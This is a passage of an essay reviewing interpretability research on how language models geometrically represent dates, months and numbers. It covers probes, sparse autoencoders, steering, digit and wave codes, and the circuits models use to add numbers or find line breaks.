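If the geometry of a language model comes from co-occurrence, it matches the world only as far as the text does. For example, in the word vectors of Karkada and colleagues, the curve of years has kinks around the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years together. The vector for "May" is out of place among the months because "may" is also a verb. Gemma mostly avoids this problem when the prompt makes clear that "May" refers to a month.

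Modell and colleagues found a larger distortion in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The years from 1900 to 1999 lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Distances along the curve matched differences in log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99, rather than the number of years between points. On this scale, 1989 to 1999 spans log(30/20), or 0.41, and 1900 to 1910 spans log(119/109), or 0.09, so the later decade is more than four times as long. The researchers tried the logarithmic scale only after the ordinary one had failed, so the fit is less impressive than a successful prediction. The logarithmic scale also seems to conflict with Karkada and colleagues' assumption that only the interval between two years matters, though the two groups studied different models and periods.

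The spacing could still be meaningful. Modell and colleagues show that distances along a curve can reflect distances between concepts even if the curve bends. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2*c*, where *c* is the cosine of the angle between them. If *c* is about 1 − *kd*² for two concepts that are a small distance *d* apart, the vectors are about √(2*k*)·*d* apart. The length of any stretch of the curve is the sum of many such short steps, so it is about √(2*k*) times the length of the corresponding stretch of the concept. On this account, two recent years would be further apart in GPT-2 than two early ones because the model distinguishes them more sharply. This may be because people write more about recent events.

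One could argue that such a curve represents patterns in text and not time. If it represents time, the kinks around the wars are errors, but if it represents co-occurrence, they are accurate. The fact that the model learned from text doesn't settle this, since someone who draws a coastline from sailors' reports has still drawn the coast, even if the drawing has mistakes. It matters more whether the model succeeds because the curve matches the text or because it matches time. A language model is trained to predict text, and a match with the text is enough to explain how well it does that. A match with the calendar helps explain success only when the right answer depends on the calendar, as when a model has to name the month five months after November.

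### Lists of directions

Probes require a researcher to decide what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are popular partly because they don't. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as

**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + *z*₃**d**₃ + …,

where **d**₁, **d**₂ and so on come from a long learned list of directions. None of the weights *z* is negative, and nearly all are zero. Researchers look at which texts give a direction a large weight and label it accordingly, for example "Eiffel Tower". The method suits concepts that are either present or absent.

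An autoencoder can make a concept with a continuous range of values look like a set of symbols. Suppose that dates lie on a circle of radius 1. Four directions, pointing east, north, west and south, can reproduce every date exactly if the autoencoder may use two at a time. If it may use only one at a time, it needs many more directions to come close. With twelve, one for each month, a date midway between two directions is 15 degrees from the nearest, and the reconstruction misses it by sin 15°, or 26 per cent of the radius. A researcher who read the list of directions would find twelve separate detectors and nothing to indicate that January is next to February, even though the dates vary continuously in the network.

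*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. In "capture", a small, fixed group of directions represents the whole curve. In "shattering", different directions cover separate parts of it. In "dilution", many directions overlap and no small group is enough. Autoencoders tested on artificial data moved from shattering through capture to dilution as they were allowed to use more directions at once.

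They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. For curves and surfaces representing concepts such as colours, days and years, reconstruction kept improving with many more directions than the shape needed dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. On the curve of years, most autoencoders had some directions that were active for years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Individual directions often responded most to one part of a curve and less to neighbouring parts, like the neurons with a preferred number that Nieder and Miller found in monkeys. This similarity is a reason for caution, because detectors with preferred values can appear in a description of something that varies continuously.

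*The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a surface on which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The 23 autoencoder directions that reconstruct this surface have labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "The word 'correlation'", and none of the labels is about rhyme.

Some of the order can be recovered afterwards. Directions that cover different stretches of one curve are rarely active together, so Bhalla and colleagues grouped directions that strongly excluded each other as well as those that were active together. This brought together the directions for temperature, for colour and for political bias. Grouping directions by how similarly they pointed worked poorly. The comparison covered only three concepts with three directions each, and Bhalla and colleagues describe their approach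 as a workaround.

### Moving the points

Steering changes activations, whereas probes, distance tables and autoencoders only describe them. In the usual method, a researcher averages the activation vectors for, for example, true statements, subtracts the average for similar false ones, and adds the difference to the network's activations during a run. This assumes that the concept is represented as a direction, so that moving further along it always means more of that concept.

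Goodfire tested the assumption on a small network that predicts the next picture of a car in a valley. The vectors for the car's different positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line from one position's vector to another's, the picture became garbled, or the car jumped to a position whose vector lay on the way. Bhalla and colleagues also report that Llama's predictions changed smoothly as they moved activations between the average points for neighbouring values of a concept.

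These results show that the position of a point affects the output, which a probe can't show. They are weaker evidence that the network uses the order of the points. If the network had learned a separate picture for each small stretch of the string, moving the activation along the string would still move the car up the hill.

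## Do language models hold numbers as magnitudes or as digits?

Numbers are a good test of format because magnitudes and digits would produce different arrangements of points inside a model. For example, 399 and 400 are close in magnitude but differ in every digit. Since 2024, researchers have reported both kinds of arrangement in language models, sometimes in the same model. They have found a line on which larger numbers are closer together, a circle for each decimal digit, a set of waves, and a mixture of value and spelling.

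### One token or several

Some of the disagreement comes from how models split numerals into tokens. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. The token for 347 doesn't indicate that the number starts with a 3 or is one more than 346, so the network can learn such facts only from how people use the tokens in text. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B receive each digit as a separate token and have to work out the number's value from them.

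When each digit is a separate token, a network that only counted tokens would also place numbers on a coarse logarithmic scale. The number of digits in *n* is log₁₀ *n*, rounded down, plus one, so 7 has one digit, 70 has two and 700 has three.

### Reading values off a line

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number from the activations of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B as the models read 9,000 addition problems, with numbers of two to ten digits. "Linearly" in the title refers to the probes. It doesn't mean that the numbers are evenly spaced, because the probes were trained on logarithms.

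The probes' predictions correlated closely with the targets in every layer, but a high correlation is easy to get with such a wide range of numbers. If the numbers of each length are evenly spread, a probe that detected only the length would already explain about 99 per cent of the variation in the logarithms. In the first layer of the smaller Llama 2 model, the predictions formed horizontal bands, one for each length. By layer 10 they lay close to the true values, so the network encoded more than the length. But in every layer, the probes came within 1 per cent of the right number less than half the time.

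A network that holds only digits could also produce such a line and let a probe recover a number's value. If three coordinates held the hundreds, tens and units of a three-digit number, a probe with weights of 100, 10 and 1 would recover its value exactly. A probe with the best weights for the number's logarithm would explain about 93 per cent of the logarithm's variation.

Zhu and colleagues also changed activations in Mistral, with mixed results. In one experiment, Mistral added 5678 and 1234. When the researchers replaced the vector at the final 8 of 5678 with the vector at the final 9 of 9999, the answer changed from 6912 to 6913, as if the first number had become 5679. A probe can recover the full value, 9999, from the transplanted vector, but that value had no effect on the sum, so Mistral seems to have used the digit rather than the magnitude.

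In the other experiment, they pushed the vectors in six middle layers along the probe's direction for the answer, and Mistral gave a larger answer in 73 per cent of cases. However, any larger number counted as a success. For 2936 + 3519, for example, the answer went from 6455 to 12515. This is evidence that the model has a direction for "more", but not that it has a scale on which each number has an exact place.

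AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked at spacing directly. They gave six models prompts that repeated numbers, such as "52=52", and recorded the activation vector at the last equals sign. The numbers came from 1 to 20 and from clusters around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. Without labelling the vectors by number, they found the direction along which the vectors varied most. In five of the six models, the numbers lay along this direction in almost the right order, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. In Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was only 0.41.

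To measure compression, the researchers calculated the factor by which the gap between neighbouring clusters changes with each tenfold increase. This factor would be about 10 on an evenly spaced scale and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where all the gaps are equal. The six models had factors between 0.54 and 1.33, far closer to logarithmic than to even spacing. When the researchers instead looked for the direction that best predicted the numbers themselves, the factors rose to between 1.15 and 14.87. A method fitted to evenly spaced targets will favour directions with more even spacing, so the spacing partly depends on how the direction is chosen.

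Length could well explain this order, since the clusters differ mainly in their number of digits. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with random strings of letters, which have a length but no numerical value. In Pythia and Mistral, the strings also formed an ordered line, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation was much weaker in GPT-2 and Llama 2, and in every model the line captured a smaller share of the variation for letters than for numbers. Length may therefore explain most of the order in some models, but probably not in all.

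### A wheel for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began by examining models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the right answer is 833, for example, the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. If it held numbers as noisy magnitudes, its errors should cluster around the right answer, as people's do when they estimate how many dots they see.

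They also asked the model to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. It was wrong for 6 per cent of pairs that differed in the units, 3 per cent for the tens and 8 per cent for the hundreds. Numbers that differ in the hundreds are at least 100 apart, so a system that compares noisy magnitudes should make the fewest errors on those pairs.

To look for digits in the activations, Levy and Geva trained a probe for each place to map a number's vector to a point on a circle. A digit *d* belongs at

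(cos(2π*d*/10), sin(2π*d*/10)),

so the ten digits are 36 degrees apart and 9 is next to 0. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91 per cent of new numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. Most other number bases gave 20 per cent or less. Mistral receives the digits separately, so its result is less surprising. Llama 3 must have learned the digits of single-token numbers from text.

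This arrangement resembles the wheels of a car's odometer, one of Lewis's examples of digital representation. Like other digital codes, it also tolerates small errors. Levy and Geva point out that a 1 per cent error could turn a magnitude of 120 into 121, whereas an error of that size in each digit would leave all three digits readable.

A single circle for all 2,000 numbers in the study recovered fewer than 1 per cent of them, but this is weak evidence against a magnitude code. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so the test requires 200 times the precision of the test for a digit, and a network that held rough magnitudes could still fail it.

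The researchers then moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change that digit by 5. Reversing the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. When Llama 3 had to add zero to the altered number, it gave exactly the intended result in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and came close in about half. Substituting a random number would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the researchers had to amplify the reversed digit 19-fold, and they accept that the model may also hold numbers in other ways.

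### Waves of many lengths

The third proposal also uses circles, but not necessarily one for each digit. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) describe number vectors as combinations of waves that repeat at different intervals. They studied Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 models, which have a single token for each integer from 0 to 999. The same 63 wave frequencies were the strongest in every model's input vectors for numbers. In most cases, a probe built from such waves identified numbers it had not been trained on with over 90 per cent accuracy, even in ordinary sentences about medicine or cooking. A probe trained on one layer generally worked on the others, except the first and last.

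Suppose that a network uses waves that repeat every 10, 100 and 1,000 numbers. The position of *n* on each is an angle, like the position of a clock hand. Going from 347 to 348 moves the hands as follows:

- the hand for 10 moves from 252 to 288 degrees;
- the hand for 100 moves from 169.2 to 172.8 degrees;
- the hand for 1,000 moves from about 124.9 to 125.3 degrees.

The hand for 10 gives the units digit, as an odometer's units wheel does. The other hands move a little with every number, as a clock's hour hand moves gradually between one hour and the next. An odometer's tens wheel instead stays at 4 from 340 to 349 and then turns to 5. A probe could read the tens digit from either the tens wheel or the hand for 100.

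A wave with a long enough period can also represent magnitude. One that repeats every 2,000 numbers completes half a cycle between 0 and 1,000, and its cosine falls throughout that range. A set of long and short waves can therefore represent both a coarse value and exact digits. However, waves alone can't produce a logarithmic number line, because each wave advances as far between 901 and 902 as between 1 and 2. If a network places neighbouring small numbers further apart than neighbouring large ones, it must represent something besides the waves or vary their strength from number to number.

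For numbers longer than three digits, the models' tokens work like digits in base 1,000. In a small Llama 3 model, Štefánik and colleagues could read a number's second-to-last three-digit piece from the vector at its last token with 99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth piece back. One would expect a noisy magnitude, by contrast, to lose the last digits of a long number before the first.

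They also corrected up to 30 per cent of wrong multiplications and 42 per cent of wrong divisions by moving activations towards a wave pattern for the right answer. This is evidence that such patterns can determine the output, but weaker evidence that poor wave patterns had caused the mistakes, because the researchers supplied the right answer and reported results for the intervention strength that worked best.

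### Similar in value or in spelling

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) used Shepard's method, asking six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from two measures. To compare values, they used a logarithmic distance under which the similarity of two numbers is essentially the smaller divided by the larger. To compare spellings, they counted the digits one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other.

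On average, value alone explained 61 per cent of the variance in the ratings, spelling alone 21 per cent, and both together 73 per cent. Marking the numbers as text strings raised the share for spelling to 31 per cent, and marking them as integers lowered it to 16 per cent. The researchers say they chose the numbers 0 to 999 because all six models have a single token for each. This is doubtful for Mixtral, since its relative Mistral 7B uses a token for each digit. But Llama 3.1 does have a single token for each of these numbers, so the influence of spelling in that model can't come directly from the tokens.

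Asking how similar two numbers are is ambiguous because it could refer to their values or their digits, and a person might also say that 785 resembles 685. To remove the ambiguity, Marjieh and colleagues described a chemist who needs a concentration of 785 parts per million and must choose between test tubes with 685 and 791. 791 is much closer in value, but 685 differs from 785 in only one digit. Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly in 37 per cent of such problems, and in 47 per cent of those with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o was wrong in 0.02 and 0.41 per cent respectively, so learning numbers from text does not inevitably cause this confusion.

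A linear probe trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activation vector at the end of the prompt predicted the logarithmic distance between two numbers with a correlation of 0.92. A probe for spelling distance reached 0.65. The vector therefore contains information about both distances. However, the probes detect a relation between the two numbers, which the model may have calculated for the rating, rather than the format in which it holds each number.

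### Cacioli's test

Cacioli (2026), an independent researcher, argues in the preprint *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* that the disagreement comes from differences in method and that the geometry is logarithmic. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres into short sentences and ran these through Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Cacioli then compared the distances between activation vectors with those predicted by logarithmic and by even spacing.

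The logarithmic table fitted better than even spacing in all 16 later layers, for both models and all three kinds of magnitude. The abstract gives correlations with it of 0.68 to 0.96, but the results section gives 0.68 as the lowest share of variance explained, which is a different measure. For numbers in Llama's best layers, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for even spacing. Nouns that were as common as the numbers showed no such line, so word frequency alone doesn't explain the pattern.

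The models' behaviour was less consistent. When they compared expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama was right 78.5 per cent of the time, and its accuracy depended on the ratio of the numbers. Cacioli estimated its Weber fraction at 0.20, similar to a person's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio, and its estimated Weber fraction was 0.53. Cacioli later added a third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and estimated its Weber fraction at 0.18, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.53.

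Llama's judgements resemble human ones less than its Weber fraction suggests. The logarithmic model of dot comparison predicts that a person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would be right about 57 per cent of the time when the numbers are in the ratio 1.05 to 1, and almost always when the ratio is 3 to 1. Llama did much better than this on the close pairs, at 75 per cent, and worse on the easy ones, at 89 per cent. Noise on a number line doesn't explain errors with numbers as different as 20 and 60, but difficulty in understanding expressions like "three dozen" might.

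For durations and distances, both models performed at chance despite the logarithmic geometry. Cacioli infers that geometry doesn't guarantee competence. That is true in principle, but the items used mixed units, so the models may have failed to convert units rather than to compare magnitudes. In a control, the vectors for equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less alike than those for different amounts in the same unit. Cacioli didn't run the single-unit version that the published plan required in this situation. The mixed units could also explain the geometry. Seconds, minutes, hours and days form a roughly logarithmic scale, so vectors grouped by unit could match the logarithmic table, much as vectors grouped by length can for numbers.

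In one part of Cacioli's study, both models scored above 97 per cent on comparisons of ordinary numerals. In another part, Mistral scored 50 per cent on such comparisons, no better than guessing, probably because of the form of the question.

Cacioli tested whether the models use the line by pushing activations along a direction for magnitude and measuring how far the probability of each answer changed. In layer 5 of Llama, the effect was 4.1 times that of random directions. In layer 23, where the geometry was strongest, it was only 1.2 times. The ratios for Mistral were much closer together, at 2.9 and 2.3. The largest effect changed the probability by only 2.8 percentage points.

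The direction is also uncertain. Cacioli's probe had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, so it fitted perfectly in every layer and would have done so even if the numbers had been shuffled. The main direction of variation did correlate with the logarithm at more than 0.8, which is somewhat reassuring. If Cacioli changed the vectors at the numbers' positions, the effect was probably weak in later layers because the network had already passed the information on. Zhu and colleagues found in Mistral that replacing the vectors at those positions affected the answer mostly before layer 14, and that after layer 20 the last position in the prompt mattered instead.

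### Does it settle the dispute?

Cacioli argues that the logarithmic line reconciles the findings of AlQuabeh and colleagues with those of Zhu and colleagues, because a smooth curve looks straight over short stretches. But the findings didn't conflict. Cacioli says Zhu's probes worked best with evenly spaced targets, but Zhu and colleagues used only logarithms as targets.

The evidence against digits is even weaker. Cacioli found that magnitude explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variance in distances, while digit count explained 8 to 15 per cent. But digit count does not depend on which digits a number contains. It is the same for 20 and 90, although a digit code would separate them.

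The choice of numbers also makes wheels hard to detect. Of the 26, only 15 and 150 have a nonzero digit after the first. Every number from 20 upwards ends in 0, so a wheel for the units digit, or a wave that repeats every ten numbers, would put them all at the same point. Cacioli had planned to look for waves only if the logarithmic and related models fitted badly, and they didn't, so the search never took place. A good fit to these numbers therefore can't rule out wheels or waves.

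Cacioli also counted about six million whole numbers in web text and found that their frequency falls roughly as *n* to the power −0.77, which broadly supports an efficient-coding explanation. But if a network used every level equally often, this frequency would produce a scale growing as *n* to the power 0.23, which is less compressed than a logarithm. The models' scales had an estimated power of 0.01, which is almost exactly logarithmic. Something else, perhaps the length of the numerals, may add to the compression.

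### From one to nine

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, studied how BERT, GPT-2 and two Qwen 2.5 models represent the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and other topics. The nine numbers were arranged similarly from task to task, even though the tasks used largely separate directions in activation space. In a Qwen model trained on mathematics, the direction that separated odd from even numbers was almost at right angles (88.8 degrees) to the direction for magnitude.

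With one-digit numbers, nobody can separate the magnitude from the digit, because 7 is both. The study by Hu and colleagues still offers evidence about the shape of the digit code. They found that the vectors became steadily less similar as the numbers grew further apart. This suits a line better than a ten-step wheel, on which 1 is only two steps from 9 but four from 5. Levy and Geva studied different models, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but Hu's result suggests that digits can have a straight order as well as a circular one.

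### Which codes can coexist?

Most of these findings are compatible. A vector with thousands of coordinates can encode a rough magnitude, precise digits and the length of the numeral at once. Levy and Geva's wheels may be a partial view of the waves, and a network that holds digits would be expected to show spelling similarity. The evidence for digits is strongest in tasks that need an exact answer, such as addition. A logarithmic line describes coarse distances well, but much of the evidence for it comes from numbers whose length rises with their value.

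The stronger claims, that a model holds numbers mainly on a line and that it holds them only as digits, can't both be true. Measuring the distances between well-chosen pairs of numbers would help to decide between them. The pairs 395–405 and 405–415 both differ by 10 and have almost the same ratio, so the two distances are about equal on a logarithmic line, and also with creeping waves. On an odometer with equal wheels, going from 395 to 405 turns both the hundreds and the tens by one step, while going from 405 to 415 turns only the tens, so the first distance is √2 times the second.

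Distances alone would not establish which code the model uses. Researchers could also replace the components that encode magnitude in the vector for 347 with those for 912, leaving the components that encode digits unchanged. They would then ask the model, in separate prompts, whether the number is greater than 500 and what the number is. If the model compares numbers by magnitude, it should answer "yes" to the first question and still repeat 347, but if it compares them by digits, it should answer "no". Changing the digits while keeping the magnitude would check the result. The experiment should include models with one token per number and models with one token per digit, because the answer may differ between them.

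## Do networks compute with the relations that their activations display?

The months can form a circle in a network's activations just because of how words appear together in text, even if the network doesn't use that circle to calculate. To find out whether a network uses such a relation, researchers have to trace a calculation from the input to the answer. They have done this most completely for small networks that add numbers.

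### Adding by rotation

Suppose the days of the week lie at equal intervals round a circle, with Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6. Friday is at 4, and four days later is 4 + 4 = 8, which is one full turn of seven plus 1, so the day is Tuesday. In degrees, each day is 360/7, or about 51.4, which puts Friday at 205.7. Turning by another 205.7 degrees gives 411.4, which is the same direction as 51.4, Tuesday's position.

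A network holds coordinates instead of angles, but it can add angles by multiplying coordinates. The point at angle A has the coordinates (cos A, sin A), and

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

Friday's coordinates are (−0.901, −0.434), and a turn of four days has the same coordinates. The first formula gives 0.812 − 0.188, or about 0.62, and the second gives 0.391 + 0.391, or about 0.78. These are Tuesday's coordinates. The network can read off the answer by taking the dot product of this point with each day's point. Tuesday scores 1, and Monday and Wednesday score 0.62.

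In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found networks that add in this way. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers from 0 to 112 on a circle of 113 places. The networks saw 30 per cent of the possible pairs in training and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

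The network studied most closely uses five circles. On a single circle with the numbers in order, neighbouring numbers would be only 3.2 degrees apart, so an answer that was off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The five circles place neighbouring numbers further apart, by about 45 degrees on one of them. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

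When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the neurons' activity that match the coordinates of the five circles, the network's loss, a measure of how little probability it gives to the right answers, fell by half. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 for random guessing. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas built from products of sines and cosines, and accuracy didn't change. This is strong evidence that the network exploits the relations its activations display. The same multiplications work for pairs of numbers that weren't in the training data, because the angles between points on the circles match the steps between the numbers.

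Similar networks sometimes use the circle differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can switch it from rotation to a "Pizza" method. In this method, the network adds the coordinates of the two points, which gives a direction halfway between them, and its neurons then double the angle. Both methods depend on angles, so finding a circle doesn't reveal which one a network uses. Networks that read pictures instead of symbols can use rotation too. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures combines waves by the angle-sum formulas.

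### A helix of numbers

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for rotation in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B as they added two numbers from 0 to 99. They described each number by nine coordinates: its value, and a sine and cosine for each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call this a generalised helix.

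To test it, they gave GPT-J one sum, such as 63 + 25, but replaced the activation vector for 63 with the helix's approximation of the vector for 17. They then measured how much the model's score for 42, the answer to 17 + 25, went up. At the most favourable layer, the average increase was:

- 8.34 with the real vector for the new number;
- 7.21 with the helix;
- 6.83 with the four circles and no line;
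- 6.13 with nine coordinates chosen to preserve as much variation as possible;
- 3.09 with a polynomial curve.

A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order didn't work. The helix therefore preserves most of the information GPT-J needs about a number, and little of that information comes from the line. This doesn't establish that GPT-J rotates anything, because a network that looked up answers in a table would also respond to a good copy of the vector for 17.

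Tracing the sum through the layers gives better evidence. Attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, bring both helices to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each position separately, then build a helix for the sum in layers 14 to 18 and turn it into an answer in layers 19 to 27. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplications that would turn two helices into a third. The helix also did worse than the nine general-purpose coordinates on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so GPT-J probably represents numbers in other ways too.

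They suggest that models use circles for accuracy, the same reason that people add with decimal digits rather than a slide rule. In their preliminary tests, the line in GPT-J was too noisy to add with reliably.

### The end of a line

Emails and computer code often have a maximum line width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict where the lines break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths to find its place in the line. In one prompt, the limit was 50 characters and the current line had 42. The next word was "aluminum", which needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model had to start a new line.

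The average activation vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe still explained 98.5 per cent of the variation in the number of characters so far, so a probe's accuracy does not show that the counts lie on a straight line.

The model represents the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, and attention heads compare this width with the count. A head transforms the vectors at two positions, takes their dot product as a score, and copies information mainly from positions with high scores. Before this transformation, the directions that probes found for a count and a width had a cosine of at most about 0.25, even when the two numbers were equal. One head's transformation rotates the curves so that each count has a cosine of nearly 1 with a slightly larger width. The head therefore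 responds when the line is almost full. The same transformation works for widths from 40 to 150, while the transformation of a random head in the same layer produced almost no alignment.

This comparison would not work if the count and the width were single numbers on a straight line, because their product would keep rising as either number grew. If both instead lie on a circle, at one degree per character, turning the count forward by 5 degrees makes its dot product with the width greatest when exactly five characters remain. The peak is broad, since with 30 characters left the dot product is still cos 25°, or 0.91 of its maximum. The extra bends in the model's curve make nearby counts easier to tell apart, and several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate of the space left.

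Gurnee and colleagues could change whether the model broke the line before "aluminum" by replacing the average vector for 42 characters with averages for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough, and removing them mainly affected the prediction of line breaks. These interventions would also work if each count had an arbitrary label, but the rotation is evidence against such labels, because a single transformation of a six-dimensional space could not line up more than a hundred arbitrary pairs.

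### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by addition, although it already represents the months in a circle and rotation seems ideal for the task. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, rather than going halfway round the circle. It does the same kind of sum for weekdays and hours.

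The researchers first located the calculation by swapping parts of activation vectors between prompts. The starting month and the number of months to add both reach the last position of the prompt, where the feed-forward part of layer 18 combines them. Using probes, the researchers found the circle of months at the word "August" in successive layers. At the last position, they found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

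The probes might have missed a circle, so transfers between different tasks are more convincing evidence. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the vector that carries the answer to "6+8=" and put it into prompts about months, and the model tended to answer "February". When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Transfers from months to sums succeeded in over 60 per cent of cases, if answers exactly 100 too large count as successes, and never made the model more likely to answer with a month.

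Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, so they would share a point on a circle of twelve months. In the addition prompt, however, they produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sums to months. Among month questions that the model answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the transfer still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63 per cent of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

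Llama still uses circles to add, but they have periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The researchers found these circles with probes trained only on ordinary sums and used them to change the model's answers about months, days and hours, though they had to amplify the circles tenfold. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the others in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent.

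Each of these neurons multiplies two quantities from the activation vector. In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one quantity from the starting point and the other from the number to add. The angle-sum formulas need this kind of multiplication, so the finding partly fills the gap in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of GPT-J.

The model may still use the circle of months to turn 14 into February, a step that Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse, or to answer questions they didn't test, such as how many months separate July from September. Their results cover only one model and one type of question, but they show that a model can have a circle of the right shape for a task, and do the task well, without rotating round that circle.

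### Does a network need attention to use relations?

Mallory argues that attention heads make networks more powerful by computing dot products between activation vectors. Information that was only implicit in the relation between two vectors then becomes available to later calculations. By contrast, a recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and compresses the text so far into a single vector. According to Mallory, it has no operation for computing the relations between the vectors of different words.

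The heads that detect the end of a line are a good example of what Mallory has in mind. They also show that the relation a head uses can differ from the one an observer would measure, since the curves for count and width barely align until the head transforms them. Computing dot products isn't sufficient for exploitation, though. The random head in the same layer also computes dot products, but its dot products are almost unrelated to the space left in the line.

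A network also does not need attention to exploit a relation. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly bring the two numbers together, and feed-forward neurons do most of the addition. Llama's 28 neurons are also in a feed-forward layer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites research on modular addition in which one-layer networks without attention learned waves of more frequencies than one-layer transformers did.

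A recurrent network could also compare an earlier vector with a later one, provided that its state still contains the earlier one. Its neurons add up their inputs and apply a curved function to the total, and squaring is enough to turn addition into multiplication:

*xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²) / 4.

The product of two numbers can be calculated from the squares of their sum and difference. For example, 3 × 5 = ((3 + 5)² − (3 − 5)²)/4 = (64 − 4)/4 = 15. A dot product is a sum of such products, and a group of ordinary neurons can approximate a square. Many recurrent networks also have gates that multiply directly.

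Transformers and recurrent networks differ mainly in how many relations they can use. A transformer keeps the vectors for all the earlier tokens in its input, so an attention head can compare the current vector with each of them. A recurrent network can use only what its state has preserved. It could probably store the width of the last line, but it would have difficulty comparing a new word with each of a thousand earlier ones.

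### Matching text or matching the world

A model that counts characters tracks a property of the text itself. What a model represents is less clear when its vectors match the positions of cities or the colours, since it may have received only text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens in on an underwater cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them, but it has no way to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts. Williams asks whether a text-only model could still represent the world through a structural match.

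Williams divides exploitation into two parts, causal sensitivity (the model responds to the relation between its vectors) and success relevance (its success depends on the match with the world). As suggestive evidence of causal sensitivity, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They identified an offset, a vector that language models add when they go from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and added it while the models processed other countries. This could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The models therefore respond to the offset at least sometimes. The experiment doesn't show that they work out the offset by comparing two vectors, an idea that Williams presents only as a speculative extension.

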